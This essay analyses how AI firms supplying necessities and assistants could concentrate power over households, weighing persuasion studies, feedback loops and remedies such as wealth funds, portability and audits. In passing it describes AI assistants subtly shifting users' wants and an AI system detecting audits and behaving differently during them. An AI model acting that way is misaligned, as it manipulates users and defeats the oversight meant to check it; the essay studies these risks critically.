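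Older forms of mass persuasion also look weak when researchers measure them carefully. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. According to Iannelli and Ai, large field experiments have found that the sales companies credit to an advertisement can be around ten times the sales it causes, because many of the buyers would have bought the product anyway. In a randomised experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, users left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Leaving had almost no effect on how polarised they were, what they thought of the candidates or whether they voted.

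These results are good reason to doubt that a few clever conversations could remake a family's values. They are weaker evidence about the effects of an assistant that the family never stops using. People who left Facebook for six weeks still had opinions formed over many years and friends who had stayed on it. An experiment like this measures what changes when one person leaves, so it can miss effects that a platform has on everyone. Similarly, if every family on a street has used the same assistant for ten years, comparing them won't reveal the effects they all share.

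### Years with one assistant

Laboratory studies mostly measure opinions on particular policies, or choices between unfamiliar products, soon after a single encounter. A value such as caring about privacy probably rests on many experiences and on the company of people who share it. Neither the 13-point shift on housing policy nor its later fading shows whether an AI system could change a value like that. The shift faded after participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and habits, whereas the father would go back to the assistant.

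Repeated conversations could have a large effect or almost none. Suppose each monthly conversation moves the father by 8 points, of which 14%, or 1.1 points, lasts. If these lasting shifts add up, he moves by about 13 points in a year. If later conversations only repeat the arguments of the first, his lasting shift may never be much more than 1 point. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among the questions their experiments leave open.

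One laboratory study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested repeated exposure, though on judgements much simpler than values. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI system's answer each time. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their own judgements also became more biased. They had no strong views about the faces, so the result is more relevant to the bookshop experiment than to politics. It suggests that an assistant could gradually change a family's sense of what is normal, such as how long a clinic usually takes to answer or how much other people pay for a flat, without trying to persuade them.

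Continuous use of an assistant could also weaken the other influences that might correct it. A family that asks it every question has less reason to ask the neighbours or compare shops, and would then rely on the assistant both for claims and for checking them. Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial did spend less time with other people, though their heavier use may not have been the cause. In most of the persuasion experiments, by contrast, participants could stop and ask somebody else.

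A better test would take families who had relied on one assistant for several years, switch a random half of them to a rival firm's assistant for a year or more, give both groups the same independent information, and then compare what they wanted. If the groups came to want different things, that would suggest the first assistant had been sustaining the families' earlier wants. If they still wanted the same things, years of use would have mattered less than people feared, unless both assistants had influenced those wants in the same way.

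## How the two kinds of control could combine, and what studies of power concentration say

The company that supplies the family's AI assistant also sells them electricity and runs the grandmother's clinic. It knows when her medication changes, and it decides how the assistant talks to the father that evening. Such a company could use its economic control to gain psychological control, or vice versa. Premise 6, that strikes, elections, courts and competition would stop correcting the situation, depends partly on this combination, because people rarely use such remedies once they no longer want them.

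### A loop with four links

The two kinds of control could reinforce each other as follows:

1. Supplying necessities gives the company data about the family, daily contact with them and a chance to make its own assistant the default.
2. The assistant uses this access to shape what they want and believe.
3. They look for alternatives less often and oppose the company less.
4. Rivals and regulators weaken, the family becomes more dependent, and the loop starts again.

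The first link is easiest to imagine with home robots. Perlo and colleagues point out that these robots move around, carry many sensors and can infer people's physical preferences. Anyone in a company or government who obtained the data could track users day and night and gain leverage over them. A company that supplies electricity could also make using its assistant a condition of the contract, and a family would probably accept because it would be little trouble. But buying electricity from a company doesn't oblige anyone to take its advice about clinics, and hardly anyone buys food or housing from the makers of today's leading assistants. If the family can install a rival's assistant in an afternoon, the loop may stop there.

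There is little evidence for the second link. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using personal details added very little to persuasion, and most of the effect faded within months. Daily contact would add repetition, but nobody has tested the effect of that over years. Perlo and colleagues imagine a robot that passes on its developer's views a little at a time while it folds laundry or helps with dinner. This would be hard to notice, but they don't show that it would work.

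The third link can fail because people may like a company and still leave it. If the nurse fails to turn up three times, the father will probably look for another clinic whatever the assistant says. Attachment to a robot might keep him from leaving for longer. According to Perlo and colleagues, people may fall in love with robots and be distraught when somebody alters them or resets their memories. A family that changed provider might have to give up a robot the children had grown up with, which would make leaving harder even if nobody's opinion of the clinic had changed. People can also lose skills they hand over to machines, as Perlo and colleagues note of drivers who rely on GPS. After ten years of letting an assistant choose, the family might not know how to compare clinics.

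The fourth link is how influence over some people's wants could reduce everyone's options. Suppose a rival clinic has fixed costs of $1 million a year and earns $500 a year from each patient before those costs. It needs 2,000 patients to break even. In a town with 20,000 patients, it can open if 20% are willing to switch, since that would bring it 4,000. If the assistant has reduced this to 5%, only 1,000 would switch, so the clinic would not open, and the 1,000 who still wanted to switch would have no rival clinic to use.

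However, a second clinic might not have to rely only on patients' payments, because a town could subsidise it or a rich competitor could run it at a loss for a few years. Powerful groups have also lost their position when the economy changed quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

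### How strong the loop would have to be

Let the strength of each link be the percentage change it produces in the next step when the previous step changes by 1%, and let *g* be the product of the four strengths. Going round the loop once turns a small advantage *x* into a further advantage *gx*, going round again adds *g*²*x*, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total is

*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *g*).

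| Strength of the links | *g* | Final size of an advantage that starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.06 | 10.7 |
| All 0.8 | 0.41 | 16.9 |
| All 0.95 | 0.81 | 53.9 |
| Three at 0.95, one at 0.1 | 0.09 | 10.9 |

If *g* is 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured these strengths. If extra access adds as little to persuasion over years as it did in the short experiments, the bottom row is probably the closest, because one weak link is enough to keep the loop small. The company could still do harm, since it would end up with roughly the leverage it started with, which is considerable for a sole supplier of heart medication.

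Power can also make people suspicious, which works against the loop. In an 80,000 Hours interview, host Zershaaneh Qureshi argued that the average user would not expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Her guest, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, replied that people could also have dismissed everything on the internet, but instead developed habits about what to trust. Hadshar accepted that people might stop using assistants that became extremely biased, but she worries about bias too mild to drive them away. If she is right, a company has to use its influence sparingly to keep it, which limits how much it can get from a family in any one year.

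Hadshar also thinks effects on people's understanding may matter more if AI advances slowly, because this kind of feedback takes time to build. A company that gains a decisive lead within months would have little need for the family's loyalty.

### What the main analyses say about dependence

In her 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar describes three routes to extreme power concentration: power grabs, economic forces, and epistemic interference, which means damage to people's understanding of events. She expects the routes to reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and confused people are less able to resist the other two routes. She calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration on its own.

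The profile discusses dependence mainly as reliance on AI advice. That advice might favour the company that built the system, either because the company trained the system to do so or because nobody thought about how the training could skew it. In Hadshar's invented scenario, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies that would together control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. People ask their AI assistants about the merger, and most of these assistants are cheaper versions of the two companies' models. The assistants give persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. Because both companies want the merger, having two of them doesn't protect anyone from skewed advice.

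On livelihoods, Hadshar is more worried about the state. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI, but that handouts are less secure than the leverage workers get from being able to strike.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company. They put at least as much weight on the fact that all three have depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Redistribution doesn't restore that dependence, and a government that hands out the wealth from AI gains "economic leverage over humans". In the example, the state can cut off the money for everything the family needs, while either company can cut off only some of it.

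In this account, the state may eventually lose power to AI systems. Officials may come to rely on systems whose decisions are too fast and complex for anyone to check, so politicians would still sign laws but have little influence over them. Hadshar limits her own analysis to power held by people. She told 80,000 Hours that she does this to keep the subject manageable, and that the distinction between human and AI power is not very important in itself.

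Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy in practice, while ordinary citizens lose their influence because the economy no longer needs them. He also warns that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their users. Because he runs an AI company, he knows what one could attempt, but the essay doesn't test whether the attempt would succeed.

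Perlo and colleagues come closest to the household's situation when they warn that people may end up depending on the owners of robots for goods and services. But the warning is only one sentence long, and the two works it cites, a macroeconomic paper about robots and Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, are mainly about growth, jobs and inequality.

| Analysis | Who gains leverage | Whether anyone has to intend it | What it covers about people's wants |
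|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A few people in companies or governments | Only for some routes | Mostly beliefs, through biased advice and persuasion |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, then states and AI systems | No | Culture as a source of what people want |
| Amodei | A very rich few, including those who run AI companies | Partly | Brainwashing of users |
| Perlo and colleagues | Owners of robots | Not for dependence | Propaganda and attachment to robots |

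These analyses give reasons to think that a firm might influence what people believe, but they mostly assume that a firm supplying necessities could set conditions on how people live, or they discuss the state's ability to do so instead. To show that a firm could set such conditions, one has to show that its customers have poor alternatives, that it can tell who disobeys, and that no court will stop it.

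The omission may be partly reasonable. A company that wants something from a million families would usually find it simpler to persuade one government to require it than to press each family separately. This argument is weaker if a machine can do the pressing, because contacting each additional family then takes almost no effort. It is also weaker when no government would agree to the demand, such as a demand to take down a post about a clinic.

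Kulveit and colleagues define a society's systems as aligned to the extent that they satisfy what people want. They also say that culture largely determines what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Together, the definition and the claim about culture imply that a company could improve a society's alignment by making people want whatever the company provides. They acknowledge this difficulty and reply that we can still study how a culture affects people's welfare. This is probably right about hunger and disease, but it helps less with the kitchen camera, where people who agree on all the facts may disagree about whether the family is worse off.

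### Why owners would care what anyone wants

A firm run by machines needs no workers, and it may not need human customers either. Drago and Laine expect that automated companies could eventually sell mostly to one another. It isn't obvious why the firm's owners would care whether the father likes cameras or what he thinks of the clinic.

The family's state payment gives each company one reason to make the family loyal, even though the two companies together gain nothing from having customers. Suppose the state taxes the two companies $50 each and pays the family $100, which the family spends with them. Ignoring the cost of the goods, which is small in a post-scarcity economy, each company gets its $50 back if the family splits its spending equally. If one company wins all the spending, it gains $50 and the other loses $50.

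The companies also have a political motive, as Chilean landowners did. Suppose a proposed law on data or land would cost a company $50 billion a year in a country with 200 million voters. The company could spend almost $250 a year on each voter to stop the law and still save money, and talking to them would probably cost much less. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent because it spent decades trying to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. The political motive seems the most convincing one while elections still matter, though it doesn't explain why a firm would care about people's taste in music or whether they marry.

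Owners who can buy everything else may still want admiration, but it may be worth less to an owner who knows that his own AI assistant produced it. Many rich people also probably care more about one another's opinions than about those of strangers living on state payments. Rivalry between owners could still give ordinary people some value. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could become a resource in cultural battles they struggle to understand. An owner fighting another over the future of AI might want a hundred million supporters, even if only to match his rival's.

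Some owners would also have beliefs about how people should live. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, one reason for hope is that rulers who were certain to stay in power would no longer gain anything by restricting free speech or torturing dissidents, though spite and fanatical ideologies could still lead them to do so. A milder conviction, like Pullman's about what was good for his tenants, might be enough.

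Of these motives, only the political one looks strong. But the objection is incomplete, because control would also take little money or effort, and people often act on weak motives when doing so is easy. Ford had to employ investigators to find out whether his workers kept tidy homes, so he needed a fairly good reason. An owner with only a mild opinion about tidy homes could have somebody add a sentence to the assistant's instructions.

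People's preferences could also change without any owner deciding that they should. A company that trains its assistant on customer satisfaction may end up with one that makes people easier to satisfy, as in Carroll and colleagues' model. Users can push in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who are trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI systems because they have such relationships themselves. Over twenty years, pressures like these might change what a whole country wants.

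Unplanned change of this kind is a danger, but it isn't yet control by the firm. An assistant that learns to please the father might agree with everything he says against the clinic, which doesn't help the company that runs the clinic. The drift becomes control when someone at the company notices that the assistant can change what people want and starts to choose the direction. An objection about motive is therefore weaker against the claim that wants would change than against the claim that a few owners would choose how they change.

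### Neglect instead of control

If owners wanted nothing from people, they might ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this neglect could kill people even if nobody intended it. AI systems that use land, energy and raw materials more productively than people do could outbid them for these resources, making necessities unaffordable while the economy grows. Food could be expensive even if virtual entertainment were nearly free. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because people account for so little of their sales.

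They compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits control better than neglect, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell the milk or meat and would have no such reason to feed an animal they couldn't use.

Hadshar takes the possibility of mass starvation seriously for a similar reason. She told 80,000 Hours that rich countries already let people in poor ones starve, although they could prevent it at trivial expense. Her comparison is a good reason to doubt that abundance guarantees generosity. It applies less well to the household, because citizens of rich countries, unlike starving people abroad, vote in the elections that decide their benefits.

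This suggests that control and neglect would threaten different people. A company has reason to influence the family while their votes affect its taxes. It has much less reason to influence a family in a country too weak to tax or regulate it, and little reason to feed them. The same household could also face control first and neglect later, if companies used their influence to make elections meaningless and so no longer needed to care what voters thought.

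Owners who cared about neither votes nor admiration might also pay for everyone's food and otherwise ignore them. The 80,000 Hours profile grants that most people might live in far better material conditions than the very richest do today, if the powerful allowed it, and that those in power might sincerely want to improve the world. Hadshar doesn't find this very reassuring, because people provided for this way would have no say in decisions and no remedy if the owners changed their minds.

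### Who would resist

Nearly everyone has a reason to stop a few firms from gaining this much power, including most people who are powerful now. The 80,000 Hours profile points out that no company's revenue equals 1% of world output. Walmart has the largest revenue, at about $680 billion, or 0.6%. A firm would have to grow enormously before it could ignore everyone else, and others would have time to notice unless it grew very fast.

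Strikes would be the first means of correction to disappear, although workers might gain leverage before they lost it. Hadshar thinks that if AI automates office work before manual work, manual workers' wages could rise for a while. Those workers could use that period to win stronger legal protections, but they would have to foresee their loss of leverage while they were doing unusually well.

Voters are a more lasting obstacle. Qureshi objected that nobody would quietly surrender voting rights that earlier generations fought for. Hadshar largely agreed that a country like the United States would keep elections, but she expects them to decide less. Parties would use biased AI systems to help choose candidates, who would compete by offering voters better payments. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believed in.

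She concedes that if parties have to outbid one another with payments, voters still have leverage over what the household needs most, and neglect becomes unlikely. The danger is in matters that voters don't follow. A party could win votes by promising to ban kitchen cameras, because everyone understands what a camera is. Campaigning on how a company trains its assistant would be harder, and people would probably ask that assistant to explain the proposal.

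Rival elites have more money and better information than voters. Landowners, other companies and the losing AI developers would all have reasons to resist the leading firms. Hadshar gives three reasons why they might not. A possible war or a dispute about rights for AI systems might distract them, secret deals might look like ordinary corruption until it was too late, and the leading firms might be able to buy them off. She notes that elites already disagree about how much to worry about AI, even though a catastrophe would harm them too. Buying off opponents has limits, because if the firms had to share their wealth with thousands of powerful people, those people could use it to resist later demands. But they might protect only themselves and leave ordinary households in the same position.

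Courts stopped Pullman from owning a town, but judges can enforce only existing laws. Perlo and colleagues examined American, British and EU policies for traditional robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents, and found a serious lack of rules for all three on power concentration and on people's attachment to machines. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will also draft and interpret laws until people can't use the legal system without AI help. The father would then have to rely on his assistant to sue the company that supplies it, unless he could get another assistant elsewhere.

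The state has the best chance of defeating a firm, since it can tax firms, regulate them or break them up. But a state that wins may keep the power for itself. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that if a government protects culture from harmful AI influence by deciding what AI systems may say, it gains great influence over how citizens see the world.

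These forms of resistance would be much more reliable if they failed independently. Suppose voters, courts, rival elites and regulators each have a 30% chance of failing to stop a firm. If those chances are independent, the chance of all four failing is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four rely on the same few AI systems for information about the firm, one undetected bias could mislead them all, and the chance of all four failing could be close to 30%. Hadshar is particularly concerned about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. She expects events will move too fast for them to manage without AI, though she also thinks AI could make finding the truth much easier. It would matter a great deal to the family whether the judge hearing their complaint and the journalist reporting it use an assistant from the company the complaint is about.

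## Arrangements that could keep supply from becoming control

One test of any remedy is whether the family could keep its food, home and assistant if the father published his post about the clinic and refused to take it down. It could not if a sole provider were free to choose its customers. Most proposed remedies would protect the family against some kinds of retaliation but not others.

The test misses cases where the assistant has already persuaded the father that the clinic is excellent, because he will then never write the post and the family will pass. A better question for premise 5, which is about what people want, is whether the assistant would compare clinics honestly if the father asked it to.

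### A share in the machines

Premise 2 fails if people own part of what replaces their work. Alaska has tried this with oil. A constitutional amendment created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and the fund received its first money in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it, and the state may invest the principal but not spend it. Residents received a dividend every year from 1982 to 2025. State law sets the dividend per person at

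*D* = 0.5 × 0.21 × (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + *I*₄ + *I*₅) / *N*,

where each *I* is the fund's net income in one of the last five years and *N* is the number of people who qualify. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500.

In 2016, when low oil prices left a hole in Alaska's budget, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the Permanent Fund dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula for setting the dividend did not bind the legislature, which has to approve the payment annually. The dividend now competes with schools and other services for the same money. In 2025, eligible Alaskans got $1,000 each.

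Alaska still does well on the father's test. The cuts applied to everybody, so a resident who attacks the governor or the oil companies gets the same payment as one who praises them. The main exception is that people sentenced for a felony lose that year's dividend, so a government that jailed its critics for felonies could also withhold their payments.

An AI fund would have to be very large to do more than supplement people's income. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* values 5% of six large companies at about $800 billion. A bill from Senator Bernie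 Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the biggest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes paying out 5% of the fund each year. The table applies that payout rate to each proposal, for 340 million Americans.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
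| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $118 |
| 50% of the biggest AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Alaska's fund, for Alaskans | over $80 billion | about $5,400, if none went to public services |

The Sanders fund would pay the household of five about $5,150 a year. They couldn't live on that at today's prices, though they might be able to if necessities got much cheaper and AI companies much more valuable. The 5% plan might not last that long, because Hill and Menke describe it as a trust that runs down. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and have no shares left.

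Altman's earlier proposal was larger. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, outlined in minami's *Summary*, proposed that companies pay 2.5% of their market value every year in shares and that landowners pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, with the proceeds going to all adult citizens. If a fund kept the shares, its stake after *n* years would be 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which is 40% after 20 years and more than half after 28. The land tax may be more dependable, because owners can't move land abroad or switch it off.

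The companies have their own reasons to offer shares. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's idea looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation. These motives don't change the dividend a share pays, but they are a good reason to check the terms attached to it.

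When ownership is shared may matter more than why. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would widen access to capital accounts, which give people investments of their own, when unemployment is around 5%. It reserves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing for unprecedented unemployment. By then, workers could no longer threaten to strike and would be asking for shares as a favour. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) points out that giving shares away is also cheaper for a company before it goes public.

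The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to solve the timing problem. A company signs a binding promise now to give away a share of any extraordinary future profits, such as those above 1% of world output. The promise has a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely. But the clause depends on profit, so it would never apply in Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, where each of the four powerful AI companies earns only $100 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of even today's world output. Even if it did apply, whoever chose the recipients would gain some of the power that the company gave up.

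### Three ways to pay the same family

Suppose the family could receive 100 a month in one of three forms: a voucher from the firm that supplies its food, a state payment funded by the firm's taxes, or income from a share in a diversified fund. The family can't sell the share, pledge it as security or lose it, and the fund has 5% of its money in the firm.

| | Firm's voucher | State payment funded by the firm | Inalienable share in a diversified fund |
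|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the father's payment alone | The firm | An official, if the law allows discretion | Nobody, unless the law changes |
| What everyone gets if the firm stops paying | 0 | 0, until the state finds other money | 95 |
| Where the family can spend it | At the firm | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Who holds the power | The firm's owners | The government and the firm | The fund's managers and the legislature |

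The voucher fails the father's test. The state payment protects him from a manager with a grudge, but not from a firm that threatens to stop paying taxes until the government deals with its critics. The fund leaves the firm with very little it can threaten to withhold.

A share protects people less if they can sell it. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed money sold theirs quickly and cheaply. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped people from selling to pay for an operation.

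Courts can protect a legal entitlement to state payments, but only while legislators leave it in place. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, so a family could still buy food while it argued its case. In 1996 Congress replaced the main welfare programme for families with one that, by law, entitles no individual to assistance.

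Conditions on a payment can help people, as they did in a Malawian trial where they improved schooling. But someone has to check whether families comply, and in doing so learns how they live. A vague condition such as "responsible conduct" also gives officials far more room to punish a family than a precise one that a court can review, such as sending the children to school.

A payment is also only as secure as the taxes that fund it. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) argue that as wages shrink, a government could at first rely on a consumption tax, which owners of capital pay when they spend their profits. Later, AI systems might use much of the economy's output, and a tax on what people consume would not cover that share. The government would then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, since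 taking more now leaves less to grow and tax later.

Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise revenue efficiently. Households also need the state not to depend on any one taxpayer. A tax on land or on many owners' spending would reduce that dependence more than a profits tax on two companies, even if all three raised the same amount. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The capital gains tax would probably leave the state less exposed to threats from a few firms.

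### Somewhere else to shop

An income does not help people if the only grocer in town refuses to serve them, so they also need a supplier that will accept their money.

The most direct remedy is a legal duty to serve, which undercuts premise 4 by stopping a monopolist from setting conditions. A 1999 law forbids water companies in England and Wales from disconnecting homes, even for unpaid bills, and other customers cover the cost. Under a similar rule for food, housing and medicine, the father could publish whatever he liked. The rule is easy to enforce for water because anyone can tell whether the tap runs. It would be harder to enforce for AI assistants, because a company could obey it and still give its critics a slower or less helpful assistant.

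Marciniak thinks the risk to rights is greatest when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A duty to serve, with written reasons and a quick appeal, addresses the opacity and the lack of review even if the monopoly survives. Regulators and judges would gain the power the company lost.

Antitrust law addresses premise 1 by blocking mergers or breaking up companies, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some data with rivals and give up exclusive contracts, but let it keep Chrome. A family that has lost its flat can't wait five years, so antitrust is more useful for preventing dependence than for rescuing people from it. It also doesn't stop ten competing companies from all requiring a camera in the kitchen.

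Portability makes existing rivals more useful. In the earlier example, a switching cost of 10 let a provider impose conditions worth 15 instead of 5. Most of that difference would disappear if the family could take its medical records and its assistant's memory to a rival in an afternoon. Toll-free telephone numbers provide some evidence for this. American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their numbers when they changed phone companies, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its margins on the affected contracts as the date approached.

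An AI assistant's memory is harder to transfer to a new provider than a phone number. European law lets people transfer data they have provided, but doesn't clearly cover what a company has inferred, such as which arguments persuade a particular user. A complete file would also be dangerous to lose, and a new provider could demand it from every applicant. Interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, avoids some of this. If any assistant could operate a family's kitchen robot, the family could change assistants without replacing the robot or handing over ten years of history.

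Towns and cooperatives could also supply necessities themselves. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private companies saw little profit in rural lines. The federal government lent money to cooperatives that farmers owned, and about 900 electric cooperatives now serve some 42 million people. Customers can therefore own a supplier of something essential, though these customers needed cheap public credit to begin. A food cooperative in an automated economy would also need land, and robots that the manufacturer couldn't switch off. Its members would control the supply, and they might want to cut off someone who annoyed them, just as a company might, so each member would need a right to stay.

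### What open models cost in security

Open-weight models give unusually strong protection against a cut-off, for the father's assistant as well as for a cooperative's farm.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives two reasons why open models may not spread power very far: the best closed models may stay ahead, and people need capital to profit from an open one. Having the best model matters less for growing potatoes than for winning lawsuits, but the need for capital matters for both.

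Altman's idea of "universal basic compute" addresses the shortage of capital. In 2024 he imagined everyone getting a slice of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* describes the idea as free access for people who can't afford AI tools. If the slice exists only on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can suspend the father's account, so the slice is just another voucher. It would pass the test if he could use it at any of several data centres, with a model of his choice.

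The main objection to open models is that criminals can download them too. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview has shown frontier models to be a danger to cybersecurity, and he thinks biological risks may follow. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, because the copies stay on other people's computers.

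Part of the conflict goes away if necessities don't require the most dangerous models. OpenAI's policy paper, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, says that some systems may need controls, but that taking part in the economy should depend on access to useful and affordable AI, not the most powerful kind. A government could leave farm and household models open while restricting frontier models. It is unclear how long this would work, because a model that can manage a person's medication needs a good deal of biological knowledge, and open models become more capable each year.

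Drago and Laine would spend more on protecting the world against AI attacks, partly because such threats strengthen the case for putting AI in a few hands. On this view, vaccines and secure software also protect people from domination, because they make it safer to let ordinary people have powerful models. If models need approval, whoever grants it decides which companies may compete, so Amodei wants that power to cover only four specific risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

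### Advice from somebody who isn't selling

None of this stops an assistant from recommending its owner's clinic. A government could attack premise 5 by forbidding the same company to supply both the goods and the advice. A similar separation has been tried in medicine, where doctors who sell drugs gain by prescribing more of them. Taiwan began separating prescribing from selling in 1997. Yiing-Jenq Chou and colleagues (2003) found that clinics without their own pharmacist became roughly 17 to 34% less likely to prescribe drugs at a visit, compared with clinics outside the policy. The policy had no detectable effect on clinics that employed a pharmacist on the premises, which were still allowed to sell drugs.

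Separation can therefore work, but companies will look for workarounds like the pharmacist on the premises. An independent assistant that earned a commission on every appointment would have much the same conflict of interest as the clinic's own assistant, so families, or the state on their behalf, would have to pay for it another way.

A duty of loyalty would let one company do both jobs but require its assistant to put the user first, as a lawyer must with a client. Evidence from finance suggests a modest benefit. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, compares American states where sellers of annuities owed customers this duty with states where they did not. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company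 directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. Courts would also have to decide what loyalty to the father requires when he and the grandmother want different things.

Disclosure costs less, but labels had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. Audits look more promising. An auditor could send an assistant 2,000 identical requests for a clinic and, in half of them, tell it that the assistant's owner also owns one of the clinics. If the assistant recommended that clinic 20% of the time when it wasn't told about the link, the auditor could reliably detect a rise to 25%. However, the audit would work only if the assistant treated the requests as real. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an AI system might likewise change its behavior when it detects an audit.

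Political bias is harder to audit than commercial bias. An assistant's advice about a clinic shouldn't depend on who owns it, so any difference based on ownership counts as bias. There is no such baseline for how an assistant should describe a tax on AI companies, and whoever set one would have considerable influence over public debate. Several rival auditors would probably be safer than a single official one.

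Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining over data. They are mainly concerned with journalists, researchers and artists, but they want consumers and communities to organise too. A representative would negotiate with AI companies over payment and how the companies may use the data. A million families could demand, for example, that AI assistants not time offers to coincide with a relative's illness. Competition law may treat such groups as cartels, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for explicit exemptions.

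This would restore something like the power to strike, but the families could withhold only new data, because the company already has copies of the old. Their threat would also be weak if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data now matter little for training. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy* argues for its position without testing it, and nobody knows how much a company would concede.

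### Whether the state becomes the new master

Many of these remedies give power to a government. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote the public's half of the shares in the largest AI companies, to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Their influence would extend across the AI industry and the wider economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. If the father criticised the government instead of the clinic, a commission loyal to the government could pressure the company that feeds him.

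A fund without votes avoids this. The US government owns about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and has no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But a passive fund leaves the old owners in charge, so the family gets a dividend and no say over the clinic. Handing the votes to citizens would spread power most widely, but small investors in America vote only about 30% of their shares, so founders who always vote could still win most of the time.

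Even passive ownership gives the state a conflict of interest. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's models. Voters could have the same conflict. Suppose a law to protect patients cut AI companies' profits by a fifth. Families living on a fund that held only AI stock would lose a fifth of their income and might vote against the law. If AI stock made up a tenth of the fund, the loss would be 2%. OpenAI's paper suggests a diversified fund, while the Sanders bill would fill its fund with AI stock.

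Democracies have some protection against officials who abuse their power, because other officials may refuse to help them. Amodei worries that automation will remove this protection in armies, since drones might carry out illegal orders that trained soldiers would question. The same could happen in a benefits office. If software makes the payments, it can cut off a recipient without any clerk's agreement. The law would therefore have to require a named person to approve each cut-off and a court to hear appeals.

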